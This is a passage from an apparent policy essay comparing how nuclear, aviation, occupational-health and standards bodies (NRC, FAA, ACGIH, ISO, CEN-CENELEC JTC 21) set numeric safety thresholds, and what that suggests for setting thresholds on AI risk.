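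Engineers also need figures they can apply to a reactor's design. Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* gives the American limits as a chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year and a chance of a large radioactive release below 1 in a million. Across about a hundred reactors, the first limit would allow one damaged core a century. France's limit for core damage is ten times stricter, although French and American regulators have access to much the same science. British regulators rely less on fixed numbers and require operators to reduce risk until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth.

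The aviation figure of one in a billion per flight-hour came from the accident record. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems had caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one such accident per ten million hours. They then assumed that an airliner has about a hundred possible system failures that could each cause a catastrophe, and divided the allowance equally:

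(1/1,000,000) × (1/10) × (1/100) = 1/1,000,000,000.

One hundred was a round number for the kinds of failure, not a count of them. The limit applies to each kind separately, so the total risk can be a hundred times higher. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) put the limit in its guidance in the 1980s and still uses it.

This method leaves little room for misreporting when regulators set the limit, but it leaves more when a manufacturer shows that it meets the limit. Before two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, Boeing had assessed what would happen if an automatic system pushed the plane's nose down by mistake. It assumed that pilots would react quickly and correctly, and it classed the fault in normal flight as "major", two levels below catastrophic. The one-in-a-billion limit applies only to catastrophic failures, so Boeing did not have to meet it for this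 fault. An AI developer that assessed its own model could similarly avoid a strict risk threshold by putting a danger in a milder category.

AI regulators would find it hard to copy either calculation, because AI has no comparable record of past failures. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI: Insights from the AI Action Summit*, a post on the OECD's AI website, describes a discussion in which participants also said the risks of general-purpose systems are hard to estimate. Others replied that the nuclear industry was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it. But nuclear engineers could estimate the chance of a rare accident from the failure rates of pumps and valves, and an AI model has no comparable parts. The NRC's comparison with everyday risks is easier to borrow because it sets the tolerable level without data on AI, though someone would still have to estimate whether a given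 model stays below it.

### ISO and the European AI standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) works through national standards bodies, one per country. It defines consensus as the absence of sustained opposition on important issues from any major group with an interest in the standard, so a few objectors may not be able to stop a draft. A draft standard passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from countries that take part in the committee are in favor and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against.

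Requiring a large majority makes an existing number hard to change. If the five participants in the example voted under ISO's rule, two opponents could defeat a change. The panel and the regulator would block any increase from an existing threshold of 25 or more, and Labs B and C would block any decrease from 27 or less. Any threshold from 25 to 27 would therefore stay in place once adopted.

If the participants moved the threshold in small steps, each needing four votes out of five, the procedure would be one of Moulin's generalized median rules. With an existing threshold of 26, the four fixed reports would be 23, 26, 26 and 28, so two of them would in effect be votes for the existing threshold. ISO's procedure is different, because its members vote on a complete text that somebody has to draft.

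The European standards organizations CEN and CENELEC run a joint committee, JTC 21, that is writing technical standards to support the AI Act. Once the European Commission has accepted a standard and published a reference to it, companies that follow the standard are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. National standards bodies nominate the experts who write the drafts, and the bodies later vote on those drafts. Larger countries' votes count for more, and a draft needs more than a bare majority to pass. Under a 2022 change to EU law, only the national bodies of EU and associated European countries may take the main decisions on standards the Commission has requested. The change was meant to limit the influence of large foreign companies.

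That change didn't affect who drafts the standards. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory found in early 2025 that more than half of JTC 21's members came from companies or consultancies. This is partly because the work takes years and companies can pay their staff to attend. The experts are supposed to seek consensus on technical questions, but a question such as how much testing is enough also involves cost.

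The work has been slow. In May 2023 the Commission asked for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. JTC 21 missed the April 2025 deadline. The first of the requested drafts, on quality management, went out for public comment in October 2025. That month CEN and CENELEC decided to let some drafts skip the final vote if they got enough support in the earlier one. In 2026 the EU postponed the duties the standards were meant to support.

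JTC 21 has no say over the Act's compute threshold because it is written into the law. But if the Commission eventually asks for standards on general-purpose models, drafters might choose the test scores and margins of error that determine which models count as dangerous. Those choices would be as open to drafting by interested parties as the old limits on workplace air were.

### Misreporting, speed and revision

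None of these bodies explicitly took the median of its members' preferred numbers. The closest parallel is SOFR, the interest rate that replaced dollar Libor, but it is a median of transaction rates rather than of preferences.

| Body | How it reached a number | Where misreporting could matter | Time taken | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (ractopamine) | Experts proposed, countries voted | Bargaining before the vote | 8 years from the first expert evaluation | None so far |
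| ACGIH | A member drafted, the committee decided | Companies' evidence and drafts | New list every year | Frequent, mostly downward |
| NRC | Share of everyday risk | Operators' risk estimates | 7 years after Three Mile Island | Main goals unchanged since 1986 |
| FAA | Accident record | Manufacturers' assessments | Needed decades of flight records | Unchanged since the 1980s |
| ISO and JTC 21 | Experts draft, national bodies vote | Drafting by company experts | Usually up to 3 years at ISO, longer at JTC 21 | ISO reviews standards every 5 years |

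A median would have helped most at Codex, where countries disagreed openly about what they wanted. Each country could have reported its preferred limit, and the drafter would have lost its advantage. But the EU would probably still have kept its ban, because it objected to the drug itself. At ACGIH, a median could have made things worse if most of the reports had come from the companies. The committee there lacked independent evidence about the chemicals.

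ACGIH was the fastest of these bodies and the one that companies influenced most. It could publish limits for hundreds of chemicals because it accepted brief, unpublished statements from their manufacturers. Checking each statement would have taken years, during which workers would have had no limit for many substances. A body that sets AI thresholds will face the same choice between speed and checking whenever a new kind of model appears. It could quickly publish a provisional number that expires on a set date unless somebody produces evidence for it.

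A safety number can last without being a good one. The aviation figure has been in use for forty years, during which accidents have fallen steeply. OSHA's limits from 1968 have lasted even longer because changing them in law proved too difficult, although the association that wrote them has since lowered many of its own.
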